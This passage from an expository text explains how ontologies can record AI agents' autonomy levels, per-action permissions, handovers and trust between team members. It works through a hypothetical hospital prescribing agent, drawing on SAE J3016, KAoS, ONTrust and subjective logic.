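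These labels are easy to mix up. Haas holds the ward's approver role, but for new orders she is closer to Feng and colleagues' operator, because at that level an agent may suggest an action but not take it until the user agrees. Their approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for something consequential. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents their scale alongside an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, whose labels describe the AI's role. "Consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale, but to the user at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines its own five levels using four kinds of authority and relates each level to an approximate range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A knowledge base should therefore store every level with its scale. The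 label can affect which controls an agent needs, since *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and requires stricter controls as they rise.

### The driving levels as an ontology

In *Ontology of autonomous driving based on the SAE J3016 standard*, Trypuz, Kulicki and Sopek translated the driving scale into description logic. Their ontology builds on BFO, which separates things that persist, such as cars and people, from things that unfold in time, such as journeys. In it, a level is a class of process, so it belongs to a stretch of driving and not to the car. The same car can be at level 3 on the motorway and level 0 in town.

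The classes differ in who performs which part of the driving task. The task includes steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to objects and events.

| Level | Class | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | NoDrivingAutomation | The driver performs the whole task |
| 1 | DriverAssistance | The system steers or controls speed; the driver supervises and does the rest |
| 2 | PartialDrivingAutomation | The system does both; the driver supervises and does the rest |
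| 3 | ConditionalDrivingAutomation | The system performs the whole task under set conditions; a person stands ready to take over |
| 4 | HighDrivingAutomation | As level 3, but nobody has to stand ready |
| 5 | FullDrivingAutomation | As level 4, but under any conditions |

Three of the axioms that separate levels 3 and 4 are:

```
ConditionalDrivingAutomation ⊑ AutomatedDriving
ConditionalDrivingAutomation ⊑ ∃hasParticipant.DDTFallbackReadyUser
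HighDrivingAutomation ⊑ ¬(∃hasParticipant.DDTFallbackReadyUser)
```

Level 3 inherits from AutomatedDriving the requirement that an automated driving system performs the whole dynamic driving task (DDT), and adds a fallback-ready user, a person who is ready to take over. Level 4 excludes such a user. If somebody records a level 4 journey with a fallback-ready user as a participant, a reasoner will report a contradiction.

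The reasoner can't infer the level, because the axioms give necessary conditions for each level but no sufficient ones. A person has to enter the level first. Permission is also hard to express in the logic. At level 4 the system may deal with a failure on its own, and Trypuz and colleagues write this as an axiom that the process has at least zero such responses, which adds nothing because it is true of every process.

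They validated the ontology by matching its elements to the standard's definitions, using it to describe the standard's examples (one of which they analyse in detail), and checking that the OWL version was consistent. They have not yet asked people who use the standard whether the ontology suits them, and leave this for future work.

A consistency check finds contradictions but misses axioms that have the wrong meaning. As printed, the axiom for level 2 requires a single function that controls both steering and speed, whereas the standard has two functions working together. The axiom for level 1 excludes only that combined function, so a system with separate functions for steering and speed satisfies it. In the worked example, a driver takes over after a failure, and her driving is classified as level 2. Another axiom allows only vehicle systems to perform driving automation, so a reasoner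 would conclude that the driver is a vehicle system, just as the ward's axiom about approvers implied that RxAgent was a person.

Formalising the standard also exposed ambiguities in it:

- "Driver" sometimes means a person and sometimes a role. The standard holds that a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver, which makes sense only if the two are separate.
- The standard often uses the same name for a function of the car and for the process that carries it out, as with parking assistance.
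- The standard does not define "normal conditions", although it describes some vehicles as designed to drive themselves under them. Trypuz and colleagues could not define the term either. They classified vehicles by capability instead, which makes a dual-mode vehicle both a conventional and a dedicated self-driving one, although most people would expect three separate types.
- The standard describes a "maneuver" only as a narrowly defined use case, so the authors turned to dictionaries and another industry document.

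They had to leave some of the meaning in prose. They report that description logic cannot express that performing the driving task means performing all its parts. The ward would have similar trouble with "stable patient". RxAgent's freedom to issue renewals depends on that term, and nobody has defined it yet.

### One level, several levels or separate permissions

The simplest way to record RxAgent's autonomy is to give the whole system one level. Since the agent issues renewals and then notifies Lund, somebody might enter level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale:

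```
rxAgent   hasAutonomyLevel   svLevel7
```

No single level gives the right answer for both order 17, a new order that needs Haas's approval, and order 18, a routine renewal that the agent may issue by itself. The agent's level is recorded as 7, so a program that looks it up releases order 17 without approval. Changing the level to 5 would stop order 17, but it would also stop order 18.

If a car has two self-driving features that need different amounts of human involvement, a single level of automation for the whole car would also misdescribe one of them. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), which proposes new law for Great Britain, describes such a car. One feature drives on motorways with a person in the driving seat who may have to take over, and the other parks the car in some car parks with nobody in charge on board.

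Giving each function its own level is more informative. The ward could record that RxAgent reads charts and calculates doses without asking, but only recommends a decision. If the agent overlooks an allergy in the chart, Haas may approve a dose without knowing that anything is missing, a risk that the single level hides. One level per function still cannot describe both orders, because the agent only recommends a decision on order 17 but makes the decision on order 18.

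The ward can instead attach a permission to each action and the context in which it applies:

```
perm1   actor        rxAgent
perm1   action       issueOrder
perm1   appliesTo    RoutineRenewal
perm1   condition    patientStable
perm1   mustInform   Dispenser
perm2   actor        rxAgent
perm2   action       proposeDose
perm2   appliesTo    NewOrder
```

A query for a permission to issue order 18 returns `perm1`, provided the chart shows that the patient is stable. The same query for order 17 returns nothing.

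| Question | One level (7) | Level per function (choosing: 7) | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May RxAgent issue order 17? | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | No |
| May RxAgent issue order 18? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it analyse charts unsupervised? | Unclear | Yes | Only if recorded |

*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) uses a similar idea, "authorised power", which is the range of actions each unit in a chain of command may take without referring to its superior. The unit may take no other actions. An OWL reasoner cannot apply this limit, because under the open-world assumption a permission missing from the ontology might still exist. The program that releases orders therefore has to treat an empty query result as a refusal.

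The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes autonomy as independence from somebody in doing something, and permissions also fit this description. A spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode has a lot of autonomy for that action, while a person who does something only when ordered has little autonomy in doing it. Either could have a different degree of autonomy for other actions.

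The drawback of listing permissions is that a hospital with 40 kinds of order and a dozen conditions could end up with hundreds of them, and no manager can see from such a list how independent the agent is. An autonomy level can still be useful as an upper limit. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. If RxAgent gained a new tool, the developer would have to renew the certificate, even if the ward had written its permissions carefully.

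Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by first having it attempt a set of tasks alone. An agent that succeeds is level 5. Otherwise, a user gives approvals, then advice, then more help in later rounds until the agent reaches a set success rate. They have not tried this procedure. It also partly measures how much help an agent needs, whereas their definition concerns how much user involvement its designers built in. The procedure and the definition give the same level only if an agent designed to ask for approval stops when nobody answers.

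### Changing autonomy during work

RxAgent's freedom may have to change mid-shift, for example when the hospital's drug list goes out of date. Researchers call the ability to change a system's freedom during operation adjustable autonomy. KAoS, which Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, makes such changes through policies that people can add or withdraw while the agents run. A policy permits an action, forbids it, requires it or waives a requirement. KAoS describes actions and their contexts as OWL classes, so a policy about all medication orders automatically covers renewals.

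| Policy | Priority | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Permits RxAgent to issue routine renewals |
| B | 5 | Forbids RxAgent to issue any order while the drug list is out of date |

A reasoner can detect that the classes of action in policies A and B overlap, and the policy with the higher priority prevails. If the list goes out of date at noon, policy B takes effect, and a software guard between the agent and the ordering system blocks the agent's renewals. Nobody has to reprogram the agent or delete policy A. When the new list arrives, policy A applies again.

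Bradshaw and colleagues (2005) distinguish what an agent is able to do, what it may do and what it must do. The ward could change only RxAgent's obligations by requiring it to report every renewal to Haas, or only its abilities by giving it access to a better drug database. The Kaa software, an addition to KAoS, can make such adjustments itself within limits set by policy. It uses decision theory to weigh expected costs and benefits, for instance when choosing between interrupting a busy person and letting the agent proceed. Somebody has to supply the probabilities and costs, which would be hard to estimate on a ward. The hospital would also need a policy on which permissions Kaa may never extend.

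### Recording a handover

A policy changes what an agent may do in general, while a handover passes a particular piece of work from machine to person, or back, often at short notice. Parashar, Sanneman and colleagues (2020) note in *A Taxonomy for Characterizing Modes of Interactions in Goal-driven, Human-robot Teams* that most research on user types assumes people and robots keep the same roles throughout an interaction, and call for more work on transitions between roles.

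In Trypuz and colleagues' worked example, a car drives itself at level 3 while a person has the role of fallback-ready user. When a fault prevents the system from continuing, the person gives up that role, becomes the driver and brings the car to a safe stop, which J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. The ontology records each role and each process as a separate individual, so an investigator can see which role the person had at each stage.

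The ontology also has a class for the system's request that a person take over, and an axiom that every request follows a system failure. Under the standard, a person also takes over when a car leaves the conditions it was designed for, such as at the end of a motorway. If the system issued a request there, a reasoner would infer a failure even if none had occurred, which would be a serious mistake in an accident inquiry.

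J3016 and the Law Commissions' scheme differ on when a person has to react. Under J3016, a fallback-ready user is expected to respond both to requests and to obvious failures such as a burst tyre, and the ontology includes both. The Law Commissions think this asks too much of someone who has been told they can stop paying attention. Under their scheme, the person must respond only to a "transition demand" that meets three criteria. The demand must use clear signals, including vibration; it must leave enough time to regain a sense of the situation; and the system must reduce the danger if the person fails to respond, at least by stopping in its lane. Reviews suggest that ten seconds may be enough, but the Commissions found no clear evidence.

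The criteria carry over to the ward. Suppose RxAgent is preparing a renewal when a poor kidney result arrives, so the order is no longer routine:

```
handover5   from           rxAgent
handover5   to             haas
handover5   task           renewOrder21
handover5   reason         kidneyResultOutOfRange
handover5   requestedAt    2026-10-05T14:02
handover5   respondBy      2026-10-05T14:12
handover5   acceptedAt     2026-10-05T14:07
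handover5   ifNoResponse   holdAndCallSecondDoctor
```

The record needs separate times for the request and the acceptance, because five minutes pass between RxAgent asking for help and Haas agreeing to give it. If the record had only one time, investigators could not tell whether a mistake at 14:04 happened before or after she took over. The ward also needs a rule for those five minutes, and the simplest is that the agent keeps the task but may not issue the order.

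Unlike a car, which can usually stop, a ward has no equally safe state. Delaying a renewal of vitamin tablets for an afternoon does little harm, but delaying insulin can be dangerous, so the record includes a second doctor. If Haas later returns the task to RxAgent, the ward should create another handover node and recheck the conditions for a routine renewal, since the reason for the first handover may still apply.

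### Legal thresholds and interdependence

The Law Commissions did not tie their recommendations to any SAE level. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* says that, in their view, the levels are legally meaningless because a vehicle is either autonomous or not. The Commissions' own wording is milder. They take much of their vocabulary from SAE's J3016 standard, and their full report quotes SAE's description of it as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative".

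They propose a legal threshold instead. An authority would approve a feature as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anybody monitoring it. While the feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat would not be responsible for the driving, and the company that put the vehicle forward for approval would answer to a regulator. People who responded to their consultation wanted a clear line, partly because research shows people are bad at monitoring a task passively. A level in the middle of a scale can leave someone legally responsible for noticing a problem they are unlikely to notice.

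The threshold rests partly on distinctions the levels already draw, above all whether a person has to watch the road. But a level 3 feature might rely on the user to notice a burst tyre, and it would then fail the Commissions' test, so a lawyer could not infer from "level 3" who is responsible. An ontology can hold both the level and the approval if it records the approval separately, with the feature, authority and date. The threshold applies to a feature while it is in use, which makes it much closer to the ward's permissions than to one level for a whole system.

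Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Coactive Design* that designers should start from how team members depend on one another rather than from the machine's autonomy, because greater independence does not by itself make a machine a better teammate. Designers using their method break a task into steps and work out who could do each step, how reliably, and who could help. They then make sure that team members can observe, predict and direct one another well enough to give that help. The team from Bradshaw's institute used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster-response contest, and finished first of 26 teams. This is limited evidence for the method, because the win also depended on the team's programmers and operators.

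The National Academies defend the older scales. They think people have misread them as describing a contest between human and machine control, when Sheridan and his co-authors meant them as general descriptions of how the two interact. Parashar and colleagues keep levels but treat them as a result of the task, the team and the environment, which comes close to Johnson and colleagues' position. Neither reply removes the need for an analysis of dependence, but that analysis cannot replace permissions, because a system may be able to do a step it is not allowed to do. For example, RxAgent could probably issue most new orders correctly, but the hospital forbids it.

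On the ward, the analysis would find dependencies that aren't recorded in any permission. Haas depends on RxAgent to notice when a renewal has stopped being routine, because otherwise she never sees the order. RxAgent depends on Haas to enter a patient's new symptoms in the chart before the next renewal is due. To represent these dependencies, the knowledge base has to include who relies on whom and for what.

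## Describing trust between team members

A single triple can record that Haas relies on RxAgent to notice when a renewal is no longer routine, but relying on the agent is different from trusting it. She may rely on it reluctantly because the hospital offers nothing else, or she may trust it and still read every chart herself.

### Goals, beliefs and the decision to rely

Much of the formal work on trust starts from two Italian cognitive scientists, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Transitivity in Trust*, write trust as a relation with five parts:

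Trust(X, Y, C, τ, g)

X is the trustor and Y is the trustee. The task τ is what X wants Y to do, g is the goal of X's that the task would achieve, and C is the context. "Haas trusts RxAgent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what she trusts it to do. To trust Y, X must have the goal and believe that Y is able to do the task, that Y is willing to do it, and that outside conditions will allow it. For example, Haas wants her stable patients to get their drugs on time. She believes that RxAgent can tell an unchanged order from a changed one, that it will keep doing so all night, and that laboratory results reach the chart before the agent reads it.

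X can hold each of the three beliefs more or less firmly. The degree of trust combines the strengths of these beliefs, and X trusts Y with the task only if that degree exceeds a threshold. For example, a degree of 0.6 is enough for a trustor whose threshold is 0.55. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, point out that although trust comes in degrees, the decision to rely on someone is yes or no. Haas, for instance, either lets the renewals go out or stops them. Her threshold also depends on how much risk she will accept.

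They argued against the economist Oliver Williamson, who thought that talk of trust adds nothing to a calculation of risk. They concede that he would be right if trust were only a probability. But the probability comes from beliefs about the trustee, and different beliefs call for different precautions. Suppose Haas is 70% confident that tonight's renewals are all correct. She will want a second check on the agent's work if she doubts its ability, but she will phone the laboratory if she doubts that it will be on time. If a knowledge base stores only the probability, a colleague cannot tell from it which precaution to take.

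The book *Trust Theory* distinguishes trust as an attitude from trust as an act. Haas may be convinced that RxAgent would choose sensible first doses but never let it choose them, because the hospital forbids it. People also rely on others without trusting them. In an example from Amaral and colleagues, a driver whose car has broken down in a remote place pays a stranger in advance to fix it because he has no other choice.

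### The kinds of trust in ONTrust

Amaral and colleagues turned much of this theory into their ontology, ONTrust. Its basic class, ground trust, is a mental state of the trustor made up of an intention and a set of beliefs about the trustee. The intention distinguishes trust from a good opinion. A mother may believe a babysitter is good with children, but she trusts the babysitter with her own only if she intends to have someone look after them. The beliefs concern the trustee's capabilities and its vulnerabilities, which the trustor expects not to interfere. The trustee can be a tool or a procedure and need not know that anyone trusts it.

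| Kind of trust | Special case of | What it adds | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | – | The trustor's intention, and beliefs about the trustee's capabilities and vulnerabilities | Lund trusts the fridge to keep insulin cold |
| Social | Ground | The trustee is an agent, and the trustor believes it intends to do what is needed | Haas trusts Lund to take care over each dose |
| Weak | Social | The trustor believes that the trustee is committed to the goal | Haas counts on a colleague to cover her lunch break because he always has |
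| Strong | Weak | The trustee has made the commitment explicitly in an agreement, and the trustor knows this | Lund trusts Haas to decide on new orders within an hour, as she promised |
| Institution-based | Ground | The trustee is a social system | A patient trusts the system that licenses pharmacists |

"Weak" and "strong" describe the commitment, not how much the trustor trusts. Haas's trust is weak in this sense even if she is almost certain that her colleague will cover for her.

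Trusted delegation is a relator, like the ward's assignments, rather than another mental state. It connects a delegator to a delegatee whom the delegator trusts at least weakly. Requiring strong trust would be too strict, because a man can delegate fetching the children to his wife, and trust her to do it, although she has never explicitly promised.

Amaral and colleagues note that an explicit commitment also affects the trustor. If John has promised to cook dinner, Mary will not start cooking, and John could fairly complain if she did. This effect is dangerous on a ward. If Lund formally agrees to check every dose against the patient's kidney function, Haas may stop checking, and the hospital loses a second check it thought it had.

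People in teams that change with every shift cannot rely on knowing each other personally. Secure Tropos, an older method for designing secure software, attaches trust to roles, so Haas can trust whichever pharmacist is on duty. Amaral and colleagues see this as similar to strong trust, because she knows that whoever holds the role is committed to its duties. They also warn that trust in a type may not extend to all its members. For example, someone who trusts adults to lift a heavy object may not trust a sick adult to do it.

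### Recording what the doctor trusts the agent to do

Suppose the ward wants to record that Haas trusts RxAgent to renew routine orders but not to set a first dose. Some earlier vocabularies would give the agent a trust rating, perhaps with a topic attached. In ONTrust the first half becomes a node with parts (names simplified):

```
trust12       is a        GroundTrust
trust12       inheresIn   haas
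trust12       dependsOn   rxAgent
trust12       hasPart     intention12
trust12       hasPart     belief12a
trust12       hasPart     belief12b
intention12   inheresIn   haas
intention12   hasGoal     routineOrdersRenewedOnTime
belief12a     is a        CapabilityBelief
belief12a     inheresIn   haas
belief12a     isAbout     comparingOrders
belief12b     is a        VulnerabilityBelief
belief12b     inheresIn   haas
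belief12b     isAbout     missingLateLabResults
```

The second half is harder. If the ward simply leaves out a node for first doses, the open-world assumption makes Haas's trust unknown rather than absent. OWL can state the absence with an axiom about Haas:

haas is a ¬∃hasTrust.(∃dependsOn.{rxAgent} ⊓ ∃isAbout.SettingFirstDose)

Here {rxAgent} is the class whose only member is RxAgent. A reasoner will now report a contradiction if somebody enters a trust node for first doses. But the axiom has no date, so the contradiction will arise even if Haas has since changed her mind. The axiom also doesn't give her reason, which may be that she has seen RxAgent choose bad first doses or that she has never seen it choose one. Huang's lecture slides *Trust* (2009) separate distrust from "untrust", which is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, by Castelfranchi,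 Falcone and Lorini, also formalises distrust, mistrust and lack of trust as distinct concepts.

In ONTrust, a belief about a capability can include a performance level. If Haas has seen bad first doses from RxAgent, the ward can record a dated belief that the agent performs poorly at that task. If she has seen none, the ward can record that she has no evidence. The software that releases orders should not read these records, because the permissions already determine what RxAgent may issue, and Haas's confidence in it must not widen them.

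### How risk arises, and how the authors checked the model

In ONTrust, risk arises from what people do because they trust. For example, Haas trusts RxAgent, so she stops reading the charts of patients on routine renewals. This brings about a situation, which satisfies her goal if patients get the right drugs on time. Otherwise it is a threatening situation, which may trigger a threat event, such as a patient taking too much of a drug that his kidneys can no longer clear. That event may cause a loss event, which damages her intention.

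One constraint in the model limits how threatening situations can come about:

```
context ThreateningSituation
inv: self.TrustorAction->size() +
     self.TrusteeAction->size() = 1
```

ONTrust requires each threatening situation to be caused by exactly one action, by either the trustor or the trustee. This constraint is written in the Object Constraint Language (OCL), a notation for conditions that diagrams cannot express. But a wrong dose on a ward usually has more than one cause. If RxAgent proposes ten times the right dose and Haas approves it without looking, the ward cannot record both actions as causes of the same threatening situation. Investigators would need that record, so a hospital that adopts ONTrust should probably relax the constraint.

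Amaral and colleagues checked the ontology by simulation. They translated their diagrams into Alloy, a logical language whose analyser generates small examples that satisfy a model. They then inspected the examples and looked for ones that made no sense. A recurring fault was a trust state that belonged to one agent but contained another agent's intention, as if Haas's trust in RxAgent rested on what Lund wanted. They added constraints to exclude such cases. For ground trust, the prose rule is that the intention and the beliefs must belong to the same trustor as the trust itself. The printed OCL is weaker:

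```
context Trustor
inv: self.groundTrust.intention.trustor.asSet()->includes(self)
```

The expression collects everyone whose intentions appear in any of Haas's trust states and requires Haas to be among them. If she has two trust states and one wrongly contains Lund's intention, the condition still holds as long as the other contains her own. The expression also leaves out beliefs. It would match the prose if it required the set to contain only Haas and included a matching condition for beliefs.

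Simulation of this kind shows that the model is consistent and that its examples fit its developers' idea of trust. They also applied the ontology to two published cases, electronic voting in Brazil and an experiment by Juravle and colleagues (2020) on trust in medical diagnoses. Each participant in the experiment read eight hypothetical scenarios about high-risk or low-risk diseases. Each scenario contained two diagnoses, and the second either confirmed or contradicted the first. In one group, a human doctor gave the first diagnosis and an AI system gave the second. Another group had the reverse order, and a third had two human doctors. After each diagnosis, participants rated their trust in it as a percentage.

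Amaral and colleagues classify the patients' trust in the human doctor as strong, because the doctor has an employment contract with the hospital. They classify trust in the AI doctor as weak, because no clear agreement backs its commitment. The first classification seems to break their own rule that the agreement must connect the trustor with the trustee, since a patient is not a party to the doctor's contract. The modellers also supplied the participants' beliefs about commitments, which the percentages did not measure. The case therefore shows that the ontology can represent the relevant facts, but not that patients think in its categories.

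### Trust along a chain

Amaral and colleagues describe trust as non-transitive, which means that it may pass along a chain but does not always. Alice may trust Bob to do something and Bob may trust Charlie to do the same thing, but Alice may judge Charlie differently. Similarly, RxAgent sometimes passes the reading of kidney tests to LabAgent, but a reasoner should not conclude from this that Haas, who trusts RxAgent, also trusts LabAgent. Amaral and colleagues also call trust non-symmetric and non-reflexive. An OWL author should therefore not declare the `trusts` relation transitive, symmetric or reflexive, or declare the opposite of these properties. Declaring it asymmetric, for instance, would rule out Haas and Lund trusting each other.

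Huang takes a different view, based on an ontology that he developed with Mark Fox. He distinguishes trust in what somebody does or produces from trust in what somebody believes. Leaving out the context, his definitions are:

trust in performance: trust_p(d, e, x) ⇔ (madeBy(x, e) → believe(d, x))

trust in belief: trust_b(d, e, x) ⇔ (believe(e, x) → believe(d, x))

In the first kind of trust, d believes the information x if e produced it. In the second, trust in belief, d believes x if e believes it. Trust in belief is transitive because implications of this kind can be chained. If Lund believes whatever a kidney specialist believes about a dose, and Haas believes whatever Lund believes about it, then Haas believes whatever the specialist believes about it.

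Trust in performance is not transitive. Haas trusts Lund's dispensing and Lund trusts a wholesaler's deliveries, but Lund does not produce the deliveries, so it does not follow that Haas trusts the wholesaler. However, a person can acquire trust in performance through trust in belief. Suppose Lund believes the kidney results that LabAgent produces, and Haas believes what Lund believes about kidney results. Then Haas believes LabAgent's results, so she trusts its performance.

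These inferences are valid, but only because the definitions contain so little. Huang's informal account of trust includes a willingness to take risks, which the formulas omit. Haas could accept a kidney result as true and still be unwilling to base an insulin dose on it. The simplified version also oddly implies that Haas both trusts and distrusts LabAgent about any result it never produces, because an implication counts as true whenever its first half is false. Amaral and colleagues consider Huang and Fox's trust in belief to be a belief, or an influence on trust, rather than trust itself. In their own account, trust includes the trustor's intention and her evaluation of the trustee, and nobody can infer one person's intention or evaluation from another's.

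Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that if X trusts Y as a doctor and Y trusts Z as a mechanic, X has reason to trust Z as a mechanic only if X also thinks Y is a good judge of mechanics. When X trusts Y and Y trusts Z for the same task, people often assume that someone who does the task well can also judge others at it, which is reasonable but not certain. If the assumption that Y is a good judge is made explicit, their account allows trust to pass from X to Z, much as Huang's does when X's trust in Y is trust in belief.

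Trust in someone's willingness is harder to pass on than trust in their ability. Z may make an effort for Y because they are friends, but X cannot expect the same. When a subtask is delegated, trust in whoever does it may also depend on the delegator's oversight. If Mary organises a conference and gives Peter the registrations, she may be ready to step in when he makes a mistake. RxAgent may likewise reject implausible results from LabAgent, a protection that Haas would lose if she used LabAgent directly.

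Reliance behaves differently from trust. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, a philosopher's blog post, calls reliance "descriptively transitive". If Haas relies on RxAgent for a given renewal and RxAgent relies on LabAgent, then Haas relies on LabAgent, whatever she thinks of it. The ward could treat reliance as transitive within a single order and record trust in separate nodes. A query could then list everything Haas relies on without any recorded trust. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, contrasts two attitudes to trust. Many accounts of online reputation treat trust as desirable and as something that should be easy to pass on. In the analysis of security protocols, trust substitutes for certain knowledge, and the less users have to trust, the better. A hospital has good reason to take the security view of the items on its list and first ask whether it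 can remove the dependence.

### Adding degrees of trust

ONTrust allows degrees of trust but does not prescribe a scale. Subjective logic, which Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, introduced, provides one that treats ignorance separately from doubt. An opinion about a statement, such as "RxAgent's next renewal will be correct", has four numbers: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a base rate a. The first three always satisfy:

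b + d + u = 1

The base rate is the probability that somebody would assign to a statement without any evidence. It determines how much of the uncertainty counts in favour of the statement, so the expected probability is b + a × u. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) gives the example (0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9), for which the expected probability is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76. With a base rate of 0.5, the same evidence would give 0.60.

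The numbers can come from counts. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) gives a mapping between an opinion and the numbers of good outcomes p and bad outcomes n behind it, which leads to:

b = p / (p + n + 2)  d = n / (p + n + 2)  u = 2 / (p + n + 2)

The 2 is the weight of the starting assumption. In the more general version in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (2018), an author can choose another weight. Suppose Haas checks 8 of RxAgent's renewals in the first week and finds all of them correct. In the second week she checks 10 more, of which 8 are correct. With a base rate of 0.5, her opinion develops like this:

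| Checked so far | Good | Bad | b | d | u | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After week 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| After week 2 | 16 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Belief stays at 0.80 in the second week because the good outcomes rise in proportion to the total. Half of the uncertainty turns into disbelief, so the expected probability falls. The first row also shows why the expected probability is not enough on its own. An agent with no record and an agent with 50 good and 50 bad outcomes both have an expected probability of 0.50, but the uncertainty is 1 for the agent with no record and about 0.02 for the other.

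The ward can attach such an opinion to `trust12` as its degree. A SHACL shape that contains a SPARQL query can check that the three numbers add up to 1, which OWL cannot do. In the formulas, uncertainty depends only on the total number of outcomes, so 50 good and 50 bad outcomes leave the same uncertainty as 100 good ones. Wang and Singh (2007), in *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems*, base certainty on a statistical measure of the evidence instead. The formulas also count a late renewal and a fatal dose as one bad outcome each, though Huang mentions versions in which encounters have different utilities.

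Opinions can also pass along a chain, with some loss at each link. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes the discounting operator, which multiplies the adviser's belief and disbelief by the listener's belief in the adviser and moves the rest to uncertainty. Suppose Haas's opinion of Lund as a judge of software is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and Lund's opinion of LabAgent is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Haas's opinion of LabAgent is then:

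- belief: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- disbelief: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04
- uncertainty: 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

Huang's formula gives about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.15 for the same inputs. He treats distrust of an adviser as a reason to believe the opposite of the advice, so Haas's slight distrust of Lund turns some of Lund's praise into disbelief. Discounting treats the same distrust as a reason to ignore Lund, which seems safer when a colleague may be mistaken but is not lying. In both methods, trust weakens over long chains. In Huang's example, four links between authorities that certify encryption keys have trust values of 1, 0.98, 0.92 and 0.96, and the whole chain has 0.866.

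Falcone and Castelfranchi object that Jøsang's approach accounts only for an adviser's sincerity. Lund may be honest about LabAgent but know nothing about software. The ward can partly answer this objection by making the first opinion about Lund's judgement of software, as in the example, rather than about Lund in general.

### Trust or mere reliance

Willingness fits Lund better than it fits RxAgent, and some philosophers conclude that nobody can trust a machine. In 1986, Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how each can fail: a person we trust can betray us, whereas something we only rely on can disappoint us. *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?* presents both sides of the dispute for artificial agents. One side holds that we can only rely on them, because predictability matters most in digital interaction and trust requires a human relationship. The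 other holds that trust may also apply to autonomous agents.

According to the philosopher Kelsall, as summarised by Amaral and colleagues, X "trustingly relies" on Y only if X believes that Y has a commitment and relies on Y to keep it. Haas can rely on Lund in this way, but to rely on RxAgent in this way, she would have to believe that a program has commitments. Amaral and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the AI doctor's intention and commitment as indirect, meaning that both really belong to the hospital that provides the service.

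This answer mixes Haas's trust in RxAgent with her trust in the hospital, and the ward would do better to record the two separately. If RxAgent misses a kidney result despite proper maintenance, she was wrong about the agent's ability, but if the hospital knowingly skipped an update, she was wrong about the hospital. A ground-trust node for the agent and a social-trust node for the hospital would show which belief was wrong and whom to approach about it.

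The ward can do this without settling the philosophical question. In ONTrust, a belief about the trustee is part of the trustor's mind, so recording that Haas believes RxAgent means well does not assert that RxAgent has intentions. Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between ability and willingness is also useful for software, in a modest sense. RxAgent may be able to detect a doubtful renewal but not report it because somebody has configured it not to interrupt doctors at night. In that case, it would help to change the setting rather than improve detection.

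### Recorded trust, measured trust and trustworthiness

The node `trust12` is recorded trust. Someone entered it on a particular day, and Haas may feel differently now. Measured trust comes from asking her or watching how often she checks the agent's work. RxAgent's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify trusting it with this goal. Calibration means matching trust to trustworthiness. Haas misses errors if she trusts the agent too much and wastes time repeating correct work if she trusts it too little.

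Some systems use the word "trust" only for recorded judgements. *TRUCE* (2025), a service for exchanging health data, has a trust ontology with classes for identity, behaviour and the truthfulness of data. Such records can help decide who gets access without representing anyone's state of mind. For human trust, *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) warns that studies may conceive of trust so differently that comparing their findings makes little sense. A hospital that imports a trust score should therefore also store the question used to obtain it.

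A stored degree of trust can omit much of what affects trust, as Juravle and colleagues' diagnosis experiment shows. Participants trusted human diagnoses more than AI diagnoses, and diagnoses of low-risk diseases more than those of high-risk ones, though the difference between risk levels was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for familiarity with technology. A confirming second opinion raised trust more when it came from a human doctor, especially for high-risk diseases. Amaral and colleagues store the degree of trust as "high" for the human doctor and "medium" for the AI doctor. They list the severity of the disease and the stage of diagnosis as influences, but a program that reads only the degree gets "medium" for both a minor rash and a possible cancer. The experiment also cannot show whether participants trusted the AI too little, because the scenarios were hypothetical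 and had no real record of correct diagnoses.

Even a value that matches the agent's average performance can mislead. Suppose Haas has checked 100 of RxAgent's renewals and found 90 correct:

| Patients | Good | Bad | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 10 | 0.89 |
| Normal kidney function | 88 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Poor kidney function | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

A stored trust value of 0.89 is about right for the ward as a whole, but it makes Haas slightly too cautious with most patients and dangerously confident with those who need her most. Separate trust nodes for the two groups would prevent this, if someone suspects that kidney function matters and sorts the outcomes by it.

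ONTrust includes signals and evidence, two sources of information that can improve calibration. Signals are messages that a trustee sends about itself, which may express confidence or uncertainty. For example, RxAgent could warn that the latest kidney result is three weeks old, so Haas would know to check that chart before relying on the agent. Evidence includes certificates, track records and recommendations. Signals need more caution than evidence because a faulty agent can also be wrong about its own uncertainty.

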